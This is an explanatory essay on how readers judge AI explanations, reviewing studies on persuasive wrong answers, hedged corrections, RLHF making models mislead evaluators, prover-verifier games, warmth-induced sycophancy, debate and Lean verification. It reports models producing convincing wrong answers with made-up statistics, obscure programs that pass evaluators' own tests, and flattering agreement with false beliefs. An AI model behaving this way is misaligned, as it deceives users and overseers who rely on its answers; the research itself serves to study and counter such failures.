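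Even so, the results may help explain why two-sided arguments looked useful with the exam problems. Without an explanation, people there could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, so an explanation was unlikely to make them much less accurate. Palta's raters already knew most of the answers. A similar pattern may also appear within the exam experiment. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 57 per cent of answers correctly after reading both sides and 47 per cent with no explanation. When they said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 62 and 80 per cent. These subgroups are only part of an already small sample, and participants sorted themselves into them, so the reversal could be chance.

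In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) propose that readers treat a model's explanation as an argument to assess rather than as an account of how the model reached its answer. A medical system, for example, could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They also point out that a doctor may see through technical wording that convinces a patient, so researchers should test explanations on the people who will use them. Palta's results suggest also testing whether doctors decide better with the arguments than without them.

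### Well-written reasons for wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied explanations deliberately made convincing. They imagine an attacker who can change how a system explains its answer but not the answer itself. They had the model Llama 3.3 70B explain right and wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions, varying the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout. Their 205 participants each saw 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, rated their trust in each from 1 to 7, and said what each rating was based on.

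Participants based about 65 per cent of their ratings on the explanation. In these ratings, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on plausible explanations can't tell when the answer is wrong.

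Part of that result comes from how the ratings were sorted. Participants chose a category after reading the answer and the explanation. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would naturally say she had relied on her own knowledge, so her rating would not be in the explanation category. Many of the ratings left in that category must come from people who had noticed nothing wrong, so it isn't surprising that they trusted right and wrong answers equally.

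The comparisons by difficulty and subject avoid this problem because they don't depend on what people said about themselves. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10, against 4.76 for right answers) and in business. In mathematics and logic, they trusted right answers more (4.98, against 3.95 for wrong ones).

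One possible explanation is that readers can check a step in mathematics themselves but have to take a medical fact on trust. This can't fully explain the difference, because people also trusted right answers much more than wrong ones in politics and history (5.00 against 3.71), where explanations also depend on facts. Perhaps they knew more history than medicine.

The explanations that best maintained trust in wrong answers tended to combine a neutral tone with statistics and citations, or with equations. Flattery and sympathy were less effective at maintaining that trust. In Jonas and colleagues' study, a scientific style also raised trust in research summaries. A language model can write in that style without any research behind it, and training can push it towards convincing explanations even when no attacker is involved.

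Everyone in this experiment saw explanations, so it can't show that people would have trusted the wrong answers less without them. It also measured trust rather than acceptance. Someone who rates their trust in an answer as 4 out of 7 might still look it up.

### Errors inside the reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people judged a model's reasoning, whereas participants in the experiments above judged or rated answers. Each person saw one picture and description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and a chain of reasoning that led to the verdict. GPT-4V wrote the original chains, and two people checked that they were sound. The researchers then edited some of them to remove a necessary step, introduce a contradiction, or add a detail that wasn't in the picture or description. Participants said whether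 the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning chain | Said it contained an error | d′ | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |

The d′ values measure how well people told each kind of flawed chain from the sound ones. Missing steps were by far the hardest to notice. They were also the most common fault in the unedited reasoning the researchers examined from six models. That fits Whately's warning about omitted premises. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, and an invented detail by checking it against the picture, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should be there.

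Some participants may have noticed a missing step and still answered no. They were asked whether the reasoning "contains" an error, and a reader could reasonably consider reasoning with a missing step incomplete rather than mistaken. Participants also knew to look for errors, so the detection rates are probably higher than they would be among people who read an explanation to get the answer.

The odds that participants reported an error were about 40 per cent lower when the reasoning chain used confident words such as "clearly" and "without doubt" than when its tone was neutral. That estimate combines sound and flawed chains, so participants may have become less willing to report any error, real or not, without getting worse at finding real ones.

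Park and colleagues argue that people trust a system because they agree with its verdict, largely regardless of how good its reasoning is. Trust and agreement were closely correlated (0.82). But trust was also lower where people had noticed an error (−0.45), and it fell by about one point when the chain of reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail. People seem to have trusted the system less when they noticed flaws, but the problem was that they didn't notice all of them.

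### Corrections that readers don't notice

An AI system can also correct a user's mistake too weakly for the user to notice. Suppose a student revising for an astronomy exam asks a chatbot for search terms on why the Earth's closeness to the Sun causes summer. The chatbot might call the topic fascinating, say that the distance explanation is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification, and then list twenty search terms. The student may copy out the terms and still believe that summer happens because the Earth is closer to the Sun.

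*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measured how often AI models object to a false statement that a user mentions while asking for something else. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received such requests from students and professors in five languages. They objected in 65 per cent of their responses. In most cases, fewer than half of these objections said outright that the statement was wrong, and the others used phrases such as "is rather improbable". About 29 per cent of all responses combined an objection with praise or agreement, and the praise or agreement tended to come first. The responses averaged 47 lines, of which two or three contained the objection.

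To test whether readers noticed, the researchers recruited 300 speakers of English, German and Chinese and told them that the task was to evaluate the models' suggestions. Each person read five responses and rated the accuracy of the user's statement before and after reading. All the statements were false. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 29 per cent of the time after an indirect objection, and 47 per cent of the time after an explicit refutation. The German speakers' figures were almost the same, at 29 and 44 per cent.

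Even when a model's response plainly described the statement as wrong, participants rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time. Whately's point about dilution applies here to the correction, a true statement that makes up a small part of a long answer to a different question. Participants had to list search terms from each response, so they had a reason to read the suggestions more closely than the remarks about the premise.

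The Chinese speakers didn't follow this pattern. Their ratings fell reliably only when a response began with praise or agreement and then objected indirectly. They reported more education than the other groups and may read indirect criticism differently, but the experiment wasn't designed to show why they differed. These results suggest that blunt corrections may not suit every reader.

The experiment included no true statements, so it can't show whether blunt corrections improve people's judgement or only make them more likely to doubt whatever the model rejects. If a model bluntly rejected a true statement, the same readers might well believe the rejection too.

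## What happens when AI systems are trained to convince or to be checked?

Most experiments on AI explanations test how readers respond to an existing model, but developers can change how a model explains things by training it further. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores higher. This rewards answers that seem right to the raters, which can include wrong answers if the raters miss the errors.

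Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them wrong, to a rater who accepts a share H of the right answers and a share F of the wrong ones. If training corrects ten of the errors, the rater accepts 10 × (H − F) more answers. If training instead makes the wrong answers more convincing, the number accepted rises by 50 times the increase in F. The table compares two invented raters.

| Rater | H | F | F after polishing the wrong answers | Gain from correcting ten errors | Gain from polish |
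|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the steps | 90% | 10% | 12% | 8 answers | 1 answer |
| Goes by impressions | 60% | 50% | 70% | 1 answer | 10 answers |

Correcting errors raises the first rater's approval eight times as much as adding polish does. For the second rater, polish has ten times the effect of correcting errors. A rater for whom H equals F gives no reward for being right.

### More convincing but no more accurate

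In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can unintentionally make a model misleading. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one imitated people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the general one imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For the programs, the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests.

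Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which was far too long to read in full in that time. For the programs, ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

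| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Change in all answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Wen and colleagues report that the models' true accuracy barely rose. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance at judging their answers.

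The table also allows a rough test of whether people simply became more accepting. Accepting more right answers lowers the error rate, while accepting more wrong ones raises it, and both raise the total accepted. If about half of the reading answers were right before and after training, people accepted about 17 points more of the wrong answers with the general reward, but only 2 points more of the right ones. With the task-specific reward, they accepted about 22 points more of the wrong answers and 10 points fewer of the right ones. If about a third of the programs were right, acceptance rose by 22 points for wrong programs and not at all for right ones. (These estimates for wrong answers differ from the published ones, which cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

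So people became more accepting and also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

Before training, people could often catch a model's wrong answer because its evidence was irrelevant or its argument switched from defending one choice to defending the other. Training removed many of these signs but not the errors. One trained model backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and an evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

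Training for approval made the arguments smoother and the programs harder to read, and both changes helped errors get past the evaluators. After training, the incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate parts, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The corresponding program from before training passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests, but its plain layout made the mistake easy to find.

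### A judge that never saw the passage

The experiment has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found that the reward models were never given the passages. The models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for matching the passage.

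The model in training also saw little of the passages, because the code cut each one short. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. Their own copy of the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

They repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned to do little more than guess.

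In a forum version of the criticism, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that their set-up was realistic. They say that some developers have to shorten texts to save computing power, and that human raters don't have time to check a long article either. But a hurried rater can at least look up a quotation, which these reward models couldn't do.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human part of the study, so we don't know whether people would have judged the repaired model's answers any better. For the programs, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs. Still, they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on the programs.

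The human results still show that training can make a model's errors harder to catch. But they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this, because a developer who noticed that the judge couldn't see the passage would fix that problem.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some separate support. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that evaluators gave the top rating rose sharply, to more than 80 per cent. In a marketplace test, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). But these are counts of misleading language, and readers may not be misled by all of it.

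### Training a model to be checked

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to train a model whose solutions people could check. Working at OpenAI, they used two kinds of model: a "prover", which writes solutions to maths problems, and a "verifier", which judges them. They define checkability by two conditions:

- Completeness means that the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them.
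- Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one from a similar prover that someone has trained to fool it.

In terms of acceptance rates, completeness requires an H of 100 per cent and soundness an F of zero. No real pair of models meets these conditions perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues tested how close training could bring them. They used school maths problems with known answers and repeated these steps:

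1. They trained a small verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. They trained a much larger prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned reward for solutions that were right and convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.
3. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material and started again with a fresh verifier.

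The sneaky prover gives the verifier examples of errors that the verifier still misses. In one example from late in training, two flatmates are splitting the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon covers 400. The solution sets out every step but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons rather than three and each pay $100 instead of $75. As the verifier learns to catch such errors, the helpful prover has to write solutions that a weak model can tell are correct. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that people would also find these solutions easier to check.

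In one test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Everyone saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so accepting more of them would not have raised people's scores. For comparison, some solutions came from a prover model rewarded only for correct answers. As training went on, this prover solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and worked out each answer in several ways, and later most of its text was unintelligible. People judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than those it had written before training.

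People judged solutions more accurately over successive rounds of checkability training. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those from before training, although the prover now solved many more problems. In a small pilot, people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions in later rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results because everyone judged the rounds in order over a month.

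Provers trained to be checkable solved fewer problems, a loss called the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points. The checkable prover solved 60 per cent of the problems, while the prover trained only for correctness solved 80 per cent.

### One model to solve and another to explain

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of this drop in performance arose because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Someone solving a hard problem may fill a page with false starts before writing a tidy proof, and would do worse if every line had to be clear to a reader.

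Kim and Lee therefore trained a "solver" only to produce correct answers. They then trained a separate "translator" to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. As in the earlier method, they also used a sneaky version of the translator, which produced arguments for wrong answers, to make the verifier harder to fool.

| Model | Problems solved |
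|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Translator, using the solver's work | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained to be both right and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator lost almost no accuracy, but mainly because it copied the solver's answers 99.8 per cent of the time. The comparison with the single prover may also exaggerate the benefit. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may be partly why it did so badly.

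The researchers didn't test whether people could check the translations. They observed only that the text generally became shorter and better structured, which could make it more fluent without making errors easier to find. The translator also has to present the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was 43 per cent of the time in this study. If readers can't catch the errors that the verifier catches, a tidy translation might mislead them more than the solver's messy working would.

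The translation is also a post-hoc explanation, so it need not show how the solver found the answer.

### Training for warmth

Developers also train models to be friendly, which can affect more than their tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models to write this way.

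The warm models were more likely to give a wrong answer, by 7.4 percentage points on average, 8.6 on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average on any of the four tests.) The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief, and 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion. So a student who says she feels low and thinks summer comes when the Earth is nearer the Sun would be at particular risk of being told she is right.

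Training in general doesn't seem to be the cause. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, changes in the error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The earlier version of their paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), also reports that instructing two models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but weaker effect.

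These models weren't trained on raters' approval, so the errors must have another source. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to soften hard truths and avoid contradiction, and that models learn these habits together from human text. This is plausible, but the rewriting may also have softened some of the content. The tests measured the models' accuracy, not whether people believed them, so they can't show whether a warm tone makes readers more likely to accept an error.

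### Persuading people with more information

An AI system may persuade people by giving them more information than they can check. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a persuader. Elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. AI systems instructed to persuade by providing information moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

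The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began arriving in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to about the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

This may be a modern case of Whately's point that a fallacy which is obvious in a few sentences can deceive when spread through a quarto volume. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4). But this doesn't show that the AI misled them, because learning several true and relevant facts is a good reason to change one's mind. The debaters also made about 50% more checkable claims after their practice, without becoming reliably more persuasive.

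The change in listeners' agreement can't show how persuasiveness relates to accuracy, because an argument that persuades them counts as a success whether its facts are true or invented. A developer who trained a model on that measure alone would reward true and invented facts equally when they persuaded equally well. The result of training would then depend on how often listeners noticed the invented facts, as it does with raters in RLHF.

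### When does a reward for convincing improve accuracy?

Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version of their game with no helpful or sneaky roles. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, whether its solution was right or wrong. They ended each round when fewer than 20 per cent of the prover's solutions were right, because by then it had found wrong solutions that scored well. They then added the prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and started the next round.

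In later rounds, the prover generally took longer to reach that point, and against some verifiers it never did in the time allowed. It also tended to reach a higher peak accuracy with larger verifiers. Rewarding the prover for being convincing could therefore produce right or wrong answers, depending on which errors the verifier could catch. Chandna and colleagues' fix fits this pattern, since their model became more accurate once it and its judge could see the whole passage, though they had changed other things too.

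However, training with a stronger verifier doesn't always produce text that people can check. In the version with two roles, a prover trained with a verifier its own size had good accuracy but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily exploit the mistakes of a model like itself. Another possible reason is that a strong verifier can follow solutions that a human reader can't, so training doesn't push the prover to write more plainly. A verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was worse still, and produced weak provers that wrote repetitive nonsense. Verifiers between these two sizes gave the best results, though Kirchner and colleagues say that better training settings might have helped the others.

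Rewarding a model only for correct answers removes the pressure to convince or deceive readers, but it doesn't encourage clear writing. The results for readers have been mixed. Wen and colleagues found that models trained this way became more accurate and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. In Kirchner's study, the same kind of reward eventually made solutions unreadable.

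Both kinds of training also need questions with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues could mark the wrong solutions for the verifier because school maths problems have an answer key, and they expect their method to be less useful where correct answers are hard or expensive to get. For many questions about policy or medicine, developers have only human judgement to train on. They can try to improve it, for instance by having a second model argue against the first, but if the raters still can't find the errors, training a model to convince them will mostly reward polished explanations.

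## How can a reader test a clear explanation from an AI system?

A reader can believe an AI system's answer, ignore it or solve the problem herself. An explanation gives her another option if it lets her check the answer with less effort than solving the problem. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide particular cases only as far as they allow this kind of checking.

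### When checking is easier than solving

Suppose an AI system claims there is a path through a maze and draws it. Finding a path might take a long search, but tracing one takes seconds. If the line crosses a wall, the reader can reject that path, though she still won't know whether another exists. She doesn't need to know how the system found the path. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its answer, so a post-hoc explanation may work just as well.

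A reader can check some facts easily. If the system gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the supporting sentence in a reference work she trusts, she only has to read that sentence.

An explanation rarely lets a reader verify a medical judgement. Suppose a system diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights the area that influenced it most. If the area is outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, though the patient may still have cancer. If the area is inside the lung, she still has to decide whether the tissue is cancerous.

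Fok and Weld sorted 29 published tests of AI explanations by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five tests where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three tests, the combination did better even when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Five is a small number of tests, and Fok and Weld sorted them when the results were already known, which may have influenced the sorting.

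### A positive test result

In this invented example, a patient has tested positive for a disease and asks a chatbot what the result means. It replies:

> The test is positive for 95 per cent of people who have the disease and negative for 95 per cent of people who don't. It therefore gives the right result 95 per cent of the time. Your result was positive, so there is a 95 per cent chance that you have the disease.

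(Doctors call the share of ill people who test positive the test's sensitivity, which is not the same thing as d′. The share of healthy people who test negative is its specificity.)

The error is in the last sentence. It takes a figure that is true of all results and applies it to positive results alone. If 1 per cent of the people who take the test have the disease, 10,000 tests come out like this:

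| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Negative | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 people who test positive, about 16 per cent, are ill. The test is still right 95 per cent of the time, but 495 of its 500 mistakes are false positives.

The patient can expose the error by asking, "Out of everyone who tests positive, how many have the disease?" She can't answer this from the chatbot's reply, because it doesn't include how common the disease is. She could also ask what would happen if nobody had the disease. Five per cent of people would still test positive, and all of them would be healthy, so a 95 per cent chance of having the disease can't follow from the test's accuracy alone.

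Rereading the reply is unlikely to help. It leaves out the missing figure, and its false conclusion closely resembles the true statement that 95 per cent of ill people test positive, much as Moses resembles Noah in a question about the ark. The same reply could also be correct. If half of the people who took the test had the disease, 4,750 of the 5,000 positive results would be right, and so would the chatbot. The patient can't tell from the wording whether the reply is true in her case.

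### Deciding before seeing the answer

One way to make people think is to have them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for techniques, such as checklists and pauses, that interrupt a doctor's quick judgement.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and was right for three-quarters of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and left it off the list displayed with its suggestion. Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, which were meant to make people think before accepting the suggestion, they had to make a choice they could later revise, click a button to see the suggestion,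 or wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people.

| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient, all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 49% | 42% |
| Explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right ingredient more than tripled with forcing, but people with no AI did much better still. Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference.

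Judging from the table, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient for about 72 per cent of meals with the plain explanation and 67 per cent with forcing. If we treat these figures as H and the 64 and 48 per cent as F, forcing raised d′ from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c from about −0.5 to −0.2. So people seem to have become more suspicious and also somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad, though the reconstruction is rough. The extra suspicion lost them nearly as many right answers as the better discrimination gained. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten and people had behaved the same way, they would have done slightly worse with forcing (63 per cent against 66).

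The three forcing designs worked about equally well, so we can't say that committing to an answer is better than waiting. On a stricter score that also counted whether people picked the best replacement, the designs reliably helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

These people had a photograph of the plate in front of them, so someone who had already noticed the rice could see that it was missing from the AI's list. The patient with the positive test has nothing similar to check the chatbot's answer against. If she guesses 95 per cent before asking, its reply will only make her more confident.

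### Two AI systems that disagree

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared debate with advice from a single expert who argued for the right answer half the time. The experts could read a text that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate after a debate, and the gap was wider with more skilled experts, who helped judges who heard both sides but misled those who heard only one.

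Debate may help a judge only when the debaters have information the judge lacks. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, as described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between strong AI models helped weaker judges when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, and helped more when the debaters had been made more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that without such a text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

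Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text, on obscure scientific and technical subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. One of the two statements was always true, so general suspicion could not have raised anyone's score, and the debate must have helped people tell true from false.

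The evidence that debate works better than a single adviser is weaker than it looks, though, because the debate group started about ten points lower and had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, and with so few people the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. Everyone in both groups had also committed to an answer beforehand, which evidently wasn't enough to help the people with one adviser.

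Debate didn't reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

A single adviser can also talk people out of correct beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who accepted the scientific consensus, accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent when an adviser argued against their initial view. Debate did better than a single adviser overall, but it helped this group more than it helped sceptics.

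In the patient's case, an opposing AI system could point out that the chatbot's explanation left out how common the disease is. The chatbot might reply that the test is equally accurate however many people have the disease, which is true in that both 95 per cent figures stay the same. The patient would then have two fluent claims that seem to conflict. Counting people, as in the table, would settle the matter, but she would have to do it herself or ask one of the systems to set it out.

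### Criticism that points to a particular line

A reader can ask one AI system to criticise another's answer, which is a simpler version of debate. The criticism helps most if it identifies a specific place to check. A list of possible mistakes, like the one shown to readers of the exam problems, may only make the reader doubt right and wrong answers alike.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a good example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked GPT-6 Astra to compare a step in a long mathematical paper with the computer code that was supposed to verify it. In about three and a half minutes, it reported that the paper's estimate needed four extra derivatives and the code's needed five. It gave the page, the equation and the lines of code, so a reader who couldn't prove either estimate could still look up both numbers.

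But the three mathematicians had told it they were worried about that step, and a system may raise an objection whenever people ask for one. So this one success can't show whether such criticism raises d′.

### Opening the source and running the code

A reader can open a cited source to check whether it exists and supports the claim. This test works only if she has reason to trust the source. Citations that nobody opens can help maintain trust in a wrong answer. One of the five successes that Fok and Weld counted involved questions that people could check against Wikipedia.

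However, checking a source can confirm an explanation's premises without showing whether its conclusion follows from them. The patient could open the manufacturer's leaflet, find both 95 per cent figures and become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Running a program tests it more thoroughly than reading it, but only for the inputs someone tries. A program that averages the two speeds of the trip to the coast runs without an error message and returns 50. An extreme input makes the mistake obvious. If the driver comes home at 1 kilometre an hour, the program returns 30.5, but the 240 kilometres take her 122 hours, so her average speed is just under 2 kilometres an hour. Ordinary inputs may not reveal a mistake. In Wen and colleagues' study, a faulty program passed every test that one evaluator had written.

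Code would also help the patient, because a simulation of 10,000 people taking the test requires the figure missing from the chatbot's reply, which is how many of them are ill. If the chatbot writes the program, she should check what it entered for that figure, because with 50 per cent the simulation will confirm the original mistake.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can check the reasoning itself. Lean is a programming language in which a proof runs without errors only if each step follows from the previous ones and the stated assumptions. The reader doesn't have to follow the proof, but she still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one she cares about, and that nobody has added an assumption or used Lean's "sorry" command, which marks a gap.

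On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company acknowledged that results without a Lean version could contain errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two more depended on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits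 outside experts.

A Lean check helps readers tell valid formal proofs from invalid ones, because only valid proofs pass. Rejecting every result that lacks one would mostly be suspicion. According to Infobae, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, though some proofs may have serious errors. Dismissing the 58 per cent without a Lean check would avoid those errors but would probably also exclude many sound results.

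Even a successful check doesn't show that the written explanation is right. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader can find the error in the written proof by trying x = 0, which makes the original expression 1 and the false factorisation −1.

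The long paper with the mismatch between four and five derivatives is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Bastounis and colleagues found several such mismatches between the paper and its Lean code. They say the code can't be used to confirm that the paper is correct, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. In that case, mathematicians can be confident of the result without knowing whether the explanation they are reading is sound, which matters to them because they want to reuse the methods.

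Lean can't supply facts about the world either. It could verify that a positive result is 95 per cent likely to be right if half of the people tested are ill, but that correct theorem would mislead our patient as badly as the chatbot did.

### What remains hard to check

Readers can overlook a missing alternative just as they overlook a missing step. Fok and Weld give the example of finding the nearest of three exits in a maze. An AI system that draws a path to one exit shows that the path exists, but not that the other two exits are farther away. They expect people to do better if the system draws the shortest path to each exit. The reader could then compare the lengths, though she would still have to trust that no shorter paths exist. An AI system that recommends a treatment can also list the alternatives, but the patient may have no way to tell whether one is missing.

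Readers have no easy way to check the answers to some questions. The patient may know that the rate of disease matters, but she still has to decide which rate applies to her. If she took the test in a general screening programme, 1 per cent may be about right. If she took it because of symptoms, the rate among people like her might be 20 per cent, and a positive result would then be about 83 per cent likely to be correct. Choosing between those rates takes medical judgement, and an AI system could defend either one in clear prose.

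Checking also takes time, even for experts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI's guide to its manuscripts ran to about 40 pages, and one mathematician found even reading the summaries overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, went through 30 of the manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were notable, and only one had a Lean proof.

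Whether a check is worth the time depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose each check takes six minutes and catches any error. If one answer in 20 is wrong, the reader spends two hours on average to find each error, which is worthwhile if a typical error would do more harm than losing two hours. If the system improves until only one answer in 200 is wrong, finding each error takes 20 hours. She may then sensibly check only the most important answers, and she will believe any errors in the rest, even those that would have been easy to catch.
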